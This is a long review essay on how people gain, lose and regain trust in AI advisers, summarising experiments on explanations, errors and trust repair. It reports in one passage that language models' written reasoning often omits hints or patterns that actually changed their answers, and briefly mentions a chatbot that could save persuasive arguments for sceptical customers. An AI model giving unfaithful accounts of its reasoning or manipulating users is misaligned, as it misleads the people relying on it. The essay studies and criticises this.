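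Distrust may reduce confirmation bias. Mayo (2015), in *Cognition is a matter of trust*, reviewed research on the tendency to think of opposites and concluded that distrust blocks confirmatory biases, stereotyping and other routine patterns of thought. If so, a suspicious user should be more willing than a trusting one to consider that her own first answer is wrong. But a long-standing dislike of AI could still bias her reading, because she already holds that attitude and may feel no need to question it.

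### Not reading the explanation

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes two routes to persuasion. People think about the arguments on the central route and use cues that take little effort, such as whether the speaker is an expert, on the peripheral route. They are more likely to take the central route when they are motivated and able to think the message through.

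In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, American students listened to a case for a compulsory exam before graduation. When the exam might start the following year, the quality of the arguments mattered most. When it was ten years away, the students relied more on whether the case came from an expert. Similarly, a user with little at stake who distrusts an AI system could reject its answer because of the source, even if the explanation is good.

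People often skim AI explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, a study meant to compare ways of presenting explanations. Online participants saw data on 15 Portuguese university students, including grades and debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. One group saw its suggestions without explanations, while the others saw them with highlighting on the data table, a bar chart or a written text. All three explanations showed which facts had counted for or against graduation.

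In the later rounds of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside one explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

The hidden instruction makes people look more careless than they were. It was in the easiest of the 15 tasks, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read on. Some people may have noticed the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew to be wrong. A glance was also often enough, since participants who decided within two seconds of seeing the AI's advice were right about as often as those who took longer.

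Participants took about twice as long over their final decision when the AI's suggestion differed from their own choice as when it matched. This counts somewhat against the idea that distrustful users discount explanations because they skim them, since someone who doubts a system will probably disagree with it more often and so have more occasions to read them. The elaboration likelihood model does not settle the question, because it allows a source both to affect how deeply people think and to serve as a shortcut.

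Distrust might still reduce reading, and one reason is that an explanation that can move a user only from 50% to 55%, as in the made-up example, is rarely worth a minute of her time. In that case her inattention would result from her estimate of the system's reliability and would not be a separate cause.

Spillner and colleagues also compared participants with and without AI experience. When the AI disagreed with them, inexperienced participants who read written explanations switched to its answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong. The text persuaded them but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Experienced participants who read the same kind of text switched 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. They rejected more good advice and much more bad advice, so they were somewhat better at telling the two apart.

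The difference looks more like a judgement about what such explanations are worth than a result of inattention. Experience with AI had no detectable effect on how long people took over their final decision, so the experienced group apparently spent as long on the explanations but gave them less weight. However, experience is not the same as distrust, and time is a rough measure of attention. The analysis was also exploratory, as Spillner and colleagues chose it after seeing that their original plan had failed. The subgroups were small, and the estimate of how much experience weakened the effect of written explanations is imprecise, ranging from about a 10% to about a 90% reduction in the odds of switching.

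### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter could make some participants distrust the source, then change one feature of the situation at a time and see how the discounting changes.

| Change | Inference about reliability | Suspicion of motive | Confirmation bias | Not reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay people to assess each explanation | Little change | Little change, or more doubts | Little change, or more faults found | Discounting shrinks |
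| Show that nobody gains from a wrong answer | Little change | Discounting shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| Show a long run of correct answers | Discounting shrinks steadily | Shrinks only if the run rules out a hidden motive | Shrinks slowly | Shrinks only if people start reading |
| Supply evidence that people can check | Discounting of that evidence disappears | Disappears once people have checked it | Remains if the evidence is open to interpretation | Remains unless people look |

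Existing studies fill in very little of this table. Nahar and colleagues' paid readers did not penalize sound "AI" arguments, which is what we would expect if they were inattentive, but they had no particular reason to distrust the source. In Warren and colleagues' study, less trusting participants used documents more. This fits both inference about reliability and suspicion, and it counts against a general unwillingness to read.

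Several causes probably operate together. The inference about reliability seems the best starting point, because it follows from elementary probability and explains why users should discount some kinds of explanation more than others. However, it describes how a careful user would reason, and there is only weak evidence that users of AI systems reason this way.

### When discounting is a mistake

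Giving a distrusted system's explanation less weight is an error only if the distrust is misplaced or the explanation's value does not depend on the system's reliability. In a made-up example, a user gives an answer a 40% chance of being right and then reads an explanation that looks sound. Her estimate rises to 70% if she is 90% sure the system is reliable, but only to 45% if she is 20% sure. Choosing between two options, she would accept the answer in the first case and reject it in the second. Her low trust makes her reject a right answer if the system is in fact reliable, but keeps her from following a meaningless explanation if it is not.

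The estimate can also be right on average and wrong for the task, as the student's may have been for genetics.

Users have reason to be cautious of even an accurate system if its explanations misstate how it reached its answers. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, no working AI made the suggestions shown to the group that saw highlighting. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance and then calculated which facts would fit them. A participant would therefore have been right not to treat the highlighting as an account of how the system worked.

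Language models' written reasoning can mislead in a similar way. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right option was always labelled A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, and the reasons they gave almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates may be out of date. Both tests were also designed to bring out the problem, so they do not show how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful.

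How much this matters depends on what the user wants from the explanation. If a system tells a loan officer that it rejected an applicant because of her debts, the statement is useful mainly as a report of what drove the decision, and the officer has little way to test it. The argument about triplets, by contrast, supports the answer three whether or not the chatbot used it to get there, and the student could have confirmed it with a textbook in a minute or two. Because she doubted the chatbot, she had good reason to check the argument, but little reason to write down four without checking it.

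## When do explanations change a distrustful user's mind?

Srinivasan and Thomason found that adding an explanation to an AI system's answer can change what distrustful users do with it, so these users give explanations at least some weight. After seeing doctors with low trust reject most of an AI assistant's correct diagnoses, they ran further experiments to test whether a well-timed explanation would make such users reconsider. But explanations can also lead doubtful users to accept wrong answers, so it matters whether they had a good reason to change their minds.

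### Explaining only when trust is low

In two of the three experimental settings, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option science questions from school exams, such as the one about DNA. In the third, doctors chose among four diagnoses. The researchers simulated the assistant to control how often it was right. For the doctors and one set of science participants, it was right 71% of the time, and the confidence it displayed matched its accuracy. For the other science participants, it was right 64% of the time and displayed more confidence than its accuracy justified.

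Participants followed the same procedure as before, rating their trust after each of 30 problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no explanations, an explanation with every piece of advice, or an explanation only when their latest rating was 4 out of 10 or lower. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the explanations, each three or four sentences long. One explanation was that water dissolves salts well because its molecules carry slight electric charges, which pull apart the charged particles in a salt crystal.

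When low-trust participants initially disagreed with the assistant, explanations that appeared only at low trust reduced under-reliance by 13–31%, depending on the setting. The sum of under-reliance and over-reliance fell by 9–38%, and final decisions became 10–19% more accurate. Most of these differences were statistically significant.

The fall in the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance is the most informative result. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write a convincing case for every option, so participants also read explanations for wrong answers. If they had believed whatever they read, over-reliance would have risen about as much as under-reliance fell, and the sum would have barely changed.

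The gains in accuracy also suggest that participants became better at accepting good advice without becoming equally prone to accept bad advice. For the science participants with the well-calibrated assistant, the published rates imply that the assistant was right in about 56% of disagreements. Switching to its answer 20 percentage points more often, regardless of the explanation's content, would have added only about 2.4 points to their accuracy (0.20 × (56 − 44)). The same change would have lowered the doctors' accuracy. They were right 74% of the time on their own, so if their errors were unrelated to the assistant's, they were right in about 48% of disagreements and the assistant in only 41%. These shares may have been different at low-trust moments.

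Participants who saw an explanation every time did worse. In the science setting with the well-calibrated assistant, constant explanations increased under-reliance among people with low trust. They also made the doctors less accurate overall. In the other science setting and among the doctors, they reduced reliance errors when trust was low but not across all decisions, which suggests that people who already trusted the assistant relied on the explanations too much.

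Srinivasan and Thomason suspect, but did not test, that constant explanations exposed people to so many misleading arguments that they stopped believing any. An assistant that is wrong 29% of the time gives about nine wrong answers in 30 problems, and after each one participants learned that a plausible explanation had supported a wrong answer. A careful reasoner would give the next explanation less weight, as with arguments from any unreliable source.

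### The wait, the small groups and the choice of moments

Participants who saw an explanation had to wait 15 seconds after the advice appeared before they could give a final answer, so the benefit may have come partly from extra time to think.

A later experiment tested delays without explanations. When trust was low, the screen displayed a message for 10 seconds claiming that the AI was thinking, and then the advice. This did not help, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the 15-second wait, because the message came before the advice, when participants had nothing new to think about. When trust was high, the researchers made participants pause for 10 seconds after seeing the advice, which reduced over-reliance. They did not test this pause when trust was low. It might have made participants reconsider, or given them time to think of more objections.

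The groups were also small, with 30 people per condition for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses, and some of these people never had low trust. Most of the analysis pools decisions, so someone whose trust stayed at 3 for 20 problems counts far more than someone whose trust dipped once. The significance test accounts for several decisions coming from the same person, but it can't compensate for having so few people. When the researchers averaged each person's results first, the trends were similar, but most comparisons at low or high trust had fewer than ten people per condition.

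A less obvious problem is that the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions but compared only the moments when trust was low. The comparison is fair the first time a participant's trust falls to 4, because nobody in the "low trust only" group has seen an explanation yet. After that, the explanations can affect trust and therefore who remains in the comparison.

Suppose ten mildly doubtful participants reject 50% of correct answers and ten deeply doubtful ones reject 80%. If everyone makes the same number of decisions, under-reliance is 65%. If explanations then raise the trust of five mildly doubtful people above 4 and don't affect anyone else, the 15 still in the low-trust group reject 70% of correct answers. Explanations appear to increase under-reliance, although nobody became more likely to reject a correct answer. If five deeply doubtful people leave the group instead, the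 figure falls to 60%, so the bias could go in either direction. Researchers could avoid it by comparing only each person's first low-trust decision, or by randomly choosing whether to show an explanation each time a person's trust is low.

Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science task with a real language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 new participants in each of two conditions. The model answered each question ten times, giving its reasoning each time, and the assistant recommended the most common answer. In the explanation condition, participants with low trust also saw one example of the reasoning that led to that answer. Their under-reliance was 44.4%, compared with 65.1% for low-trust participants without explanations. This second positive result makes it less likely that the first was due to chance, although this comparison also includes only moments when trust was low.

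Together, the experiments are good evidence that distrustful users don't always ignore explanations. They don't show that distrustful users give explanations as much weight as trusting users do, because most of the successful explanations were shown only when users' trust was low. Distrustful users could still discount an explanation somewhat even when it changes their decision.

### Arguments against the assistant's own answer

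Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to help people who trusted the assistant too much. When a user's trust was 9 or 10, the assistant gave reasons its recommendation might be wrong. In one case, it recommended a diagnosis of acute laryngitis but added that pain in the patient's right tonsil and under the jaw might point to tonsillitis or pharyngitis.

When trust was high, these counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23%, reduced the sum of the two reliance errors by 19–36%, and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Giving them every time was less useful, as it was with supporting explanations. In the science setting with the overconfident assistant, it left high-trust participants worse off than giving no explanation. In each setting with a well-calibrated assistant, another group saw supporting explanations when trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. These two groups had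 the highest accuracy and the lowest sum of reliance errors, so the two kinds of explanation did not interfere with each other.

Some of the benefit may again have come from slowing people down, because the 10-second pause at high trust worked without any argument. In the version with Llama, the counter-explanation could also act as a warning that the model had been inconsistent, since the assistant could give one only if at least one of the model's ten attempts had led to the other answer.

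### Telling people why an aid makes mistakes

The supporting explanations and counter-explanations concerned particular answers. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found in *The role of trust in automation reliance* that a general account of why a system makes mistakes can also restore trust. Students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also classified each slide.

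The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. Students who had an explanation trusted and relied on the aid more. Unlike in the studies of the investment game and the fact-checking system, some of the distrust in these experiments came from watching a system fail, and an explanation still had an effect.

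But the explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them. This may be because people find an error less alarming when they know its cause, whatever the error rate. Someone who saw an aid miss an obvious soldier might conclude that it was useless, then change her mind on learning that there was an ordinary technical reason, even though the aid was no more accurate than before.

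Whether such an account improves decisions depends on how specific it is. Suppose an aid often mistakes shadows for people. A user who knows this can doubt its reports on slides with heavy shadow and accept its reports on the others. A user told only that the terrain is difficult has a reason to forgive the errors but can't predict the next one, even though that account could also be true and raise trust.

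### Good explanations for wrong answers

Recent language models can argue fluently for almost any answer, including answers that few users can check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such arguments affect users who cannot easily work out the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of highly selective engineering colleges. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem.

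Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before answering. The researchers chose the problems so that four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A separate model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

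The gap in the table is the share of right answers that participants accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. It would be 100 points for someone who judged every answer correctly and zero for someone who guessed.

| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Found explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
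| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |

Participants most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model wrote it afterwards and it did not record R1's reasoning. They also accepted more wrong answers with it than with any other explanation. Palod and colleagues concluded that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgement.

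The table does not support so sharp a contrast. Every kind of explanation made people better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the full trace helped as much as the two-sided arguments. Compared with the answer alone, the summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, a pattern the researchers reported only for two-sided arguments. "False trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%.

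The differences in accepting wrong answers could also be due to chance. The one-sided argument raised acceptance by 3.8 points, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. The true standard error is probably larger, because each person made several judgements. The two-sided arguments lowered acceptance by 7.3 points, about one standard error. The one-sided argument had its clearest effect on right answers, where it raised acceptance by 13.6 points, roughly twice the standard error.

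Participants accepted more answers when they found the reasoning traces helpful, but their judgements were less accurate. They accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they found helpful, and 55.8% of their judgements on those problems were correct. For traces they found unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Finding a trace helpful was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right. But participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

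None of these participants had a bad experience with the system first, so the experiment does not show how a distrustful user would respond. But it gives developers who want to win over such users a reason not to choose explanations by asking people which ones they like.

### Explanations with nothing behind them

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) invented "bogus explanations", which had nothing to do with how the answers came about. Online participants listened to short clips of ten songs from the Eurovision Song Contest, an annual competition between countries, and read the lyrics. They guessed whether each song had come first or last, then saw predictions from an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could revise their guesses.

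The researchers simulated the AI, setting its accuracy at 50% and having it contradict participants on about half the songs. One group of 40 people saw only the predictions, while the other 40 also saw a paragraph by ChatGPT explaining each one. For each explanation, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most. One paragraph praised an Austrian singer's "emotive delivery" and the song's upbeat tempo, although the AI supposedly knew only the lyrics, title, singer and country.

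Participants rarely changed their minds, whether or not they saw explanations. Both groups switched to the AI's answer about 8% of the time when it disagreed with them. Seven people who saw explanations switched at least once, compared with ten who saw none. On a trust questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without. Only 31 people completed the questionnaire, and there were no statistically significant differences in switching or in views of the AI.

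Participants may have rarely switched answers because they sensibly resisted meaningless explanations, but they could equally have been reluctant to revise a first guess, since the group without explanations switched just as rarely. Participants were right 63–70% of the time on their own, so they had little reason to follow an AI that was right half the time. Because they switched so rarely, the study could hardly have detected whether explanations made doubtful users even less willing to follow advice.

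The participants' comments suggest they had trouble recognising bogus explanations. Of the 23 who commented on plausibility, ten called the explanations somewhat, fairly or very plausible, and only two called them implausible. One participant noticed that explanations for different songs contradicted one another, but nobody remarked that some described music the AI could not have heard. Their doubts about the AI kept them from following its worst advice, but apparently not because they had recognised that its explanations were bogus.

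### What makes the difference

An explanation seems most useful when trust is unduly low, and giving one every time can make explanations less persuasive. A system would therefore need to know when a user distrusts it, which is hard to tell in practice. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from how often the assistant had been right, how confident it had been and how its record compared with the user's own. Their best estimate correlated at 0.51 with the trust that users reported. No method scored above 0.5 for detecting low trust, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms and where 1 is perfect.

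Asking users directly works better, and in a separate test, being asked did not noticeably change how they relied on the assistant. However, participants in these experiments learned the right answer after every problem. Users who rarely find out whether advice was right may report low trust for reasons that have little to do with the system's accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason also warn against using knowledge of people's trust to manipulate them. For example, a seller's chatbot could save its best arguments for sceptical customers, and this tactic would work just as well for a bad product.

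Participants' ability to reject bad explanations seems to have depended more on whether they could check them than on timing. The doctors could compare an argument with the symptoms on the screen and with their own medical knowledge. The exam participants usually could not check the working, and no kind of explanation raised their accuracy above 60.4%, when guessing would have given 50%. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 51–59% with the various explanations. So an explanation may help a little even when the user can't fully check it, perhaps because some bad arguments contain visible gaps. The tasks also differed in other ways, and nobody has yet varied only how easily a distrustful user can check an explanation.

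The form of an explanation can also affect whether it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the later experiment on student drop-outs, Spillner and colleagues found that participants with AI experience who read written explanations switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Similar participants who saw bar charts switched 53% of the time when the AI was right and 59% when it was wrong. The groups were small, so this doesn't prove that text is better, but reporting only how often people switched would have made the charts look more successful.

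An explanation can help a distrustful user most when its flaws would be easy to see if the answer were wrong. A chatbot could have told the student that encoding an amino acid takes four bases because DNA has four kinds of base. That sounds reasonable and agrees with her first answer, but if she counts the combinations, she finds that three bases are enough. The same count supports the correct explanation, and she can do it without trusting the chatbot's arithmetic.

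## How much trust does a failure cost, and how fast does it return?

The student stopped believing the chatbot after one wrong answer, and a correct answer about DNA did not restore her trust. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is generally easier to lose than to gain. Experiments with machines mostly support this. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people looked at a series of images and then tried to recognise them over 40 trials with help from an automated aid. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

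This imbalance isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose a user has seen a system give nine right answers and one wrong one, so she estimates that it is right 90% of the time. Another right answer raises her estimate to 10 out of 11, or 91%. A wrong answer lowers it to 9 out of 11, or 82%. The wrong answer changes her estimate nine times as much because it is more surprising. To show that people overreact to failures, a study would have to find a larger drop than this, or find that failures still count for more than successes when a system is right only half the time.

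In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes chose a human forecaster over it, even when the algorithm was more accurate. They called this "algorithm aversion".

Later evidence is mixed. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, had 189 South Korean investors read identical advice from either a human expert or an AI adviser. Before any errors, the investors trusted the AI more (4.79 versus 4.44 on a seven-point scale). In a second study, most participants saw their adviser make a mistake. Trust in the AI and in the human changed similarly over three rounds, with no sign that people punished the AI more. The published test isn't decisive, because it also includes participants whose adviser made no mistake.

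Even a brief loss of trust can be harmful. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust rose over time as people watched an AI perform well, but fell immediately after they trusted it on a case where it did worse than they would have done. Their own accuracy suffered on the next case. This came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming.

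### What makes a failure cost more

Errors seem to damage trust more when they come early. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. Each photograph had a species label, supposedly from an AI, and highlighting on the parts of the image that supported the label. Of the 40 labels, 19 were right. Half the participants saw all the right labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust after every five photographs.

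The order of right and wrong labels mattered only to participants who had studied entomology. Those who saw right labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw wrong labels first began with low trust and mostly kept it through 19 correct labels in a row. Only 8 of these 27 people said their trust had risen slightly. Eleven said they had never trusted the system, and five said their trust had fallen, although the system had improved. One noticed the improvement but had found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous".

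Both groups of entomologists saw the same 40 labels, but those who saw the errors first gave a lower estimate of the system's accuracy, which is consistent with confirmation bias. On a longer trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order just missed statistical significance. The system was wrong more than half the time, so those entomologists had good reason for their low trust. Novices trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't recognise its mistakes.

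Early errors can affect how much people rely on a system as well as how they rate it. *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) summarises another study in which early errors had a lasting effect on reliance, while later ones reduced it only briefly. People may also judge reliability too soon. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants judged how reliable a simulated robot was before they had seen enough to be confident.

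Madhavan and colleagues found that errors on easy tasks reduce trust more than errors on hard ones. Swapping 50 and 5000 is particularly damaging because the student could see at once that it was wrong and couldn't blame a difficult question. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, found a similar but small effect when 657 people forecast prices over 12 rounds. The system's forecasts were nearly perfect except in round six, when they were almost 20% off. Trust afterwards averaged 66.6 out of 100 among people forecasting cryptocurrencies, which the instructions described as highly unstable, and 63.2 among people forecasting stocks. The two groups saw different price data, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the gap.

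How much trust people lose after an error also depends on what kind of system they think they are using. In another of Candrian and Scherer's experiments, 286 people predicted students' grades with help from a system that made one large error. Half had read that it was a self-learning "AI" and half that it was a rule-based "algorithmic" system, but both groups saw identical forecasts. Trust after the error averaged 67.1 in the AI group and 57.1 in the algorithm group. The algorithm group also thought a similar error was more likely to happen again, which suggests that a failure reduces trust less when people see it as a one-off or expect the system to learn from it.

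Confident errors are especially damaging to trust. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five misleading confidence estimates could lower trust over many later interactions, and that the decline was clearest when the system was confident and wrong. When a system displays 60% confidence, users should expect it to be wrong four times in ten. Repeated errors at 95% give them reason to doubt the confidence display as well as the system's answers, and they might otherwise have used that display to decide when to follow the system.

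Easy tasks and high confidence both lead users to expect a right answer. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) measured such expectations directly in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*. Their 218 participants read six job applicants' CVs and saw an algorithm's estimate of each applicant's suitability. Three estimates were accurate and three were 40% too low. After each applicant, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 and said whether the estimate was what they expected. Average trust was 2.97 for accurate estimates and 2.53 for inaccurate ones. Participants' own ratings differed from the algorithm's by about 15 points when it was accurate and 27 when it was not.

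Statistically, unmet expectations accounted for the whole difference in trust and a little under half of the difference in behaviour. But participants answered both questions at the same time, and someone who disagreed with an estimate would probably give low marks on each. The researchers also chose expectations as the link only after registering a different plan. The result is consistent with surprise causing the loss of trust, but does not establish it.

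Surprise is also an imperfect sign of error. The answer about DNA differed from the student's own, but it was correct. If she lowers her trust whenever an answer differs from hers, she will lower it most when she could have learned something from the system.

### One bad investment

Han and Ko's second study followed 294 investors through three rounds of hypothetical advice. Everyone received good advice in the first round. In the second, about two-thirds learned that the recommended fund had lost money. Half of them then read an explanation that attributed the loss to causes such as a decline in biotechnology shares, described the adviser's limitations and suggested how to treat later recommendations.

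The bad recommendation lowered trust by about 0.95 points on the seven-point scale, compared with continued good advice. One round later, the loss had almost disappeared.

| Group | Trust after round 1 | Trust after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The table gives little support for Han and Ko's conclusion that explanations repaired trust and raised it above its starting level. Trust rose in all three groups, including the one that saw no error, and people who read an explanation finished only 0.02 points above those who did not. The rise without an explanation was nearly as large as the rise with one, though it narrowly missed statistical significance.

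Han and Ko found a significant difference between the two error groups over the three rounds. Since the groups began and ended at almost the same level, that difference must come mainly from round two. They also report that the explained group recovered more between rounds two and three. If so, it must have fallen further before its members read the explanation. A group that starts lower has more room to recover, so the larger recovery is weak evidence that the explanation worked.

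Investors who knew more about finance reacted more strongly to the error and recovered more afterwards, though this effect was small. The figures combine people who had an AI adviser with people who had a human one. Nobody invested real money, and the study measured what people intended to do, so it can't show whether the explanation helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

### Reliability that rises or falls

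Trust might recover more slowly from a long period of poor performance than from a single mistake. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked 98 people to judge whether pictures made of blue and orange squares contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An automated aid recommended an answer. Over 300 trials, the aid improved from 50% to 100% reliability for one group and declined from 100% to 50% for the other, changing by ten percentage points every 50 trials.

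Trust fell as the aid got worse, but it also fell in the group whose aid was improving. In a second experiment, the aid started at 70% and improved to 100%, and trust rose. Rittenberg and colleagues concluded that trust is hard to regain after people have used an unreliable system, and advised introducing automation only once it is reliable enough. The starting point matches an experiment by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, which suggested that trust tends to rise when a system's accuracy is above about 70% and fall when it is below.

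However, participants never found out whether the aid had been right. They could only compare its recommendations with their own uncertain answers. If a participant is right 70% of the time alone, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's, she agrees with an aid that is right half the time on 50% of trials and with a perfect aid on 70%, so she sees a 50-point improvement in accuracy as only a 20-point rise in agreement. Trust may have failed to recover partly because participants could hardly tell that the aid had improved. This can't be the whole explanation, because trust did rise in the group whose aid improved from 70% to 100%, even though that improvement would be harder to see (a rise in agreement from 58% to 70%).

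A follow-up by the same laboratory, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), complicates this finding. It used a similar task with 80 people but had them answer before seeing the recommendation. This time trust didn't change detectably in either group, but reliance did. When the aid disagreed with them, participants tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it declined. The two trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant alone.

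Participants may not have noticed the aid's reliability. The person who is right 70% of the time is wrong in only 30% of her disagreements with a 50% reliable aid, but in all of her disagreements with a perfect one. People are probably less sure of their wrong answers and give them up more easily, so they would switch more often as the aid improved even if their opinion of it stayed the same.

### An illustrative model

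A simple model shows how an imbalance between losses and gains would play out over time. The numbers are made up for illustration. Trust runs from 0 to 1. Each success closes 10% of the gap to full trust, and each failure removes 30% of current trust:

After a success: new trust = old trust + 0.1 × (1 − old trust)

After a failure: new trust = 0.7 × old trust

One failure lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.56. Trust rises back to 0.79 after seven successes and 0.81 after eight, so recovering from a single failure takes about eight successes.

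Over many uses, trust settles around the level T at which average gains equal average losses. If the system is right with probability p,

p × 0.1 × (1 − T) = (1 − p) × 0.3 × T, so T = p ÷ (3 − 2p)

| System is right | Trust settles near |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.25 |
| 70% of the time | 0.44 |
| 90% of the time | 0.75 |
| 99% of the time | 0.97 |

A trust rating and an accuracy rate are different scales, so trust of 0.75 in a system that is right 90% of the time isn't necessarily too low. But the model implies that removing the last few errors would raise trust considerably. It also produces a threshold like the one Yu and colleagues found. A user who starts at 0.44 will gain trust on average if the system is right more than 70% of the time, and lose trust if it is right less often.

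The model roughly matches how fast trust recovered in the "AI" in Candrian and Scherer's grade-prediction task, but not in the "algorithmic" system. After the error, trust in the "AI" rose by about 2.4 points per round without any apology or other repair statement. Starting from the same level, the model predicts an average rise of 2.7 points per round over the next five rounds. It predicts a faster rise for the "algorithmic" system, 3.5 points per round, because trust in it had further to climb. Trust in that system actually rose more slowly, by about 1.6 points per round.

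Other results contradict the model more directly. In the model, each success closes only a tenth of the gap in trust between someone who has seen an error and someone who has not, but in Han and Ko's study the gap shrank from about 0.95 points to 0.14 in one round. The entomologists' trust instead recovered more slowly than the model predicts. Even if the early errors had reduced their trust to zero, 19 correct labels should have restored it to 0.86, but it stayed low. The model tracks only the current level of trust, so it cannot represent a bad first impression that changes how people respond to everything afterwards.

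The model also predicts nearly full trust after 50 flawless trials, but this did not happen in the two experiments where an aid improved from 50%. This objection is weaker because the model assumes that users can see each success and failure. Finally, the model uses the same rates of gain and loss for everyone, though no single pair of rates is likely to fit all users. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found distinct patterns of trust change, including some that depart from Bayesian updating, and could predict a person's type with 70% accuracy.

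### From one answer to AI in general

A failure might lower a user's trust in one answer, in a whole system, in the company that made it, or in AI generally. Sometimes the damage stays narrow. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, when a system's confidence was misleading for one type of input, participants lost trust in its answers to that type.

Many trust questions don't distinguish an answer from the system behind it. Hunsicker and colleagues asked, "How much do you trust the algorithm?" after every applicant, and acknowledge that participants could have been thinking of either the estimate or the algorithm. They also asked about the system's competence after each set of three applicants. On five-point scales, inaccurate estimates lowered trust ratings by 0.44 points and competence ratings by 0.18. People may have thought worse of the bad estimates than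 of the algorithm that produced them, though the questions also differed in wording and timing.

None of these experiments measured whether a failure reduced trust in the system's maker or in AI generally. Han and Ko asked about general trust in AI but treated it as a stable trait, so their results can't show whether a bad investment changed it. People with more general trust in AI gave higher ratings throughout, but there was no sign that their trust changed differently from other people's from round to round.

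There is better evidence that broad beliefs affect trust in a particular system. In Candrian and Scherer's experiments, the label "AI" reduced the effect of an error. Chu and colleagues told some people that a job-interview training system used an advanced AI model and others that it used a basic one. The first group agreed more with the same output and were more willing to use the system.

Whether a failure spreads upwards in the same way may depend on what the user blames. If the student thinks the chatbot got 50 and 5000 wrong because its maker released it without proper testing, she has reason to doubt the company's other products. If she thinks all chatbots are bad with numbers, she has reason to doubt other companies' chatbots too, but only on arithmetic.

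## Do apologies, explanations, promises and denials repair trust in a machine?

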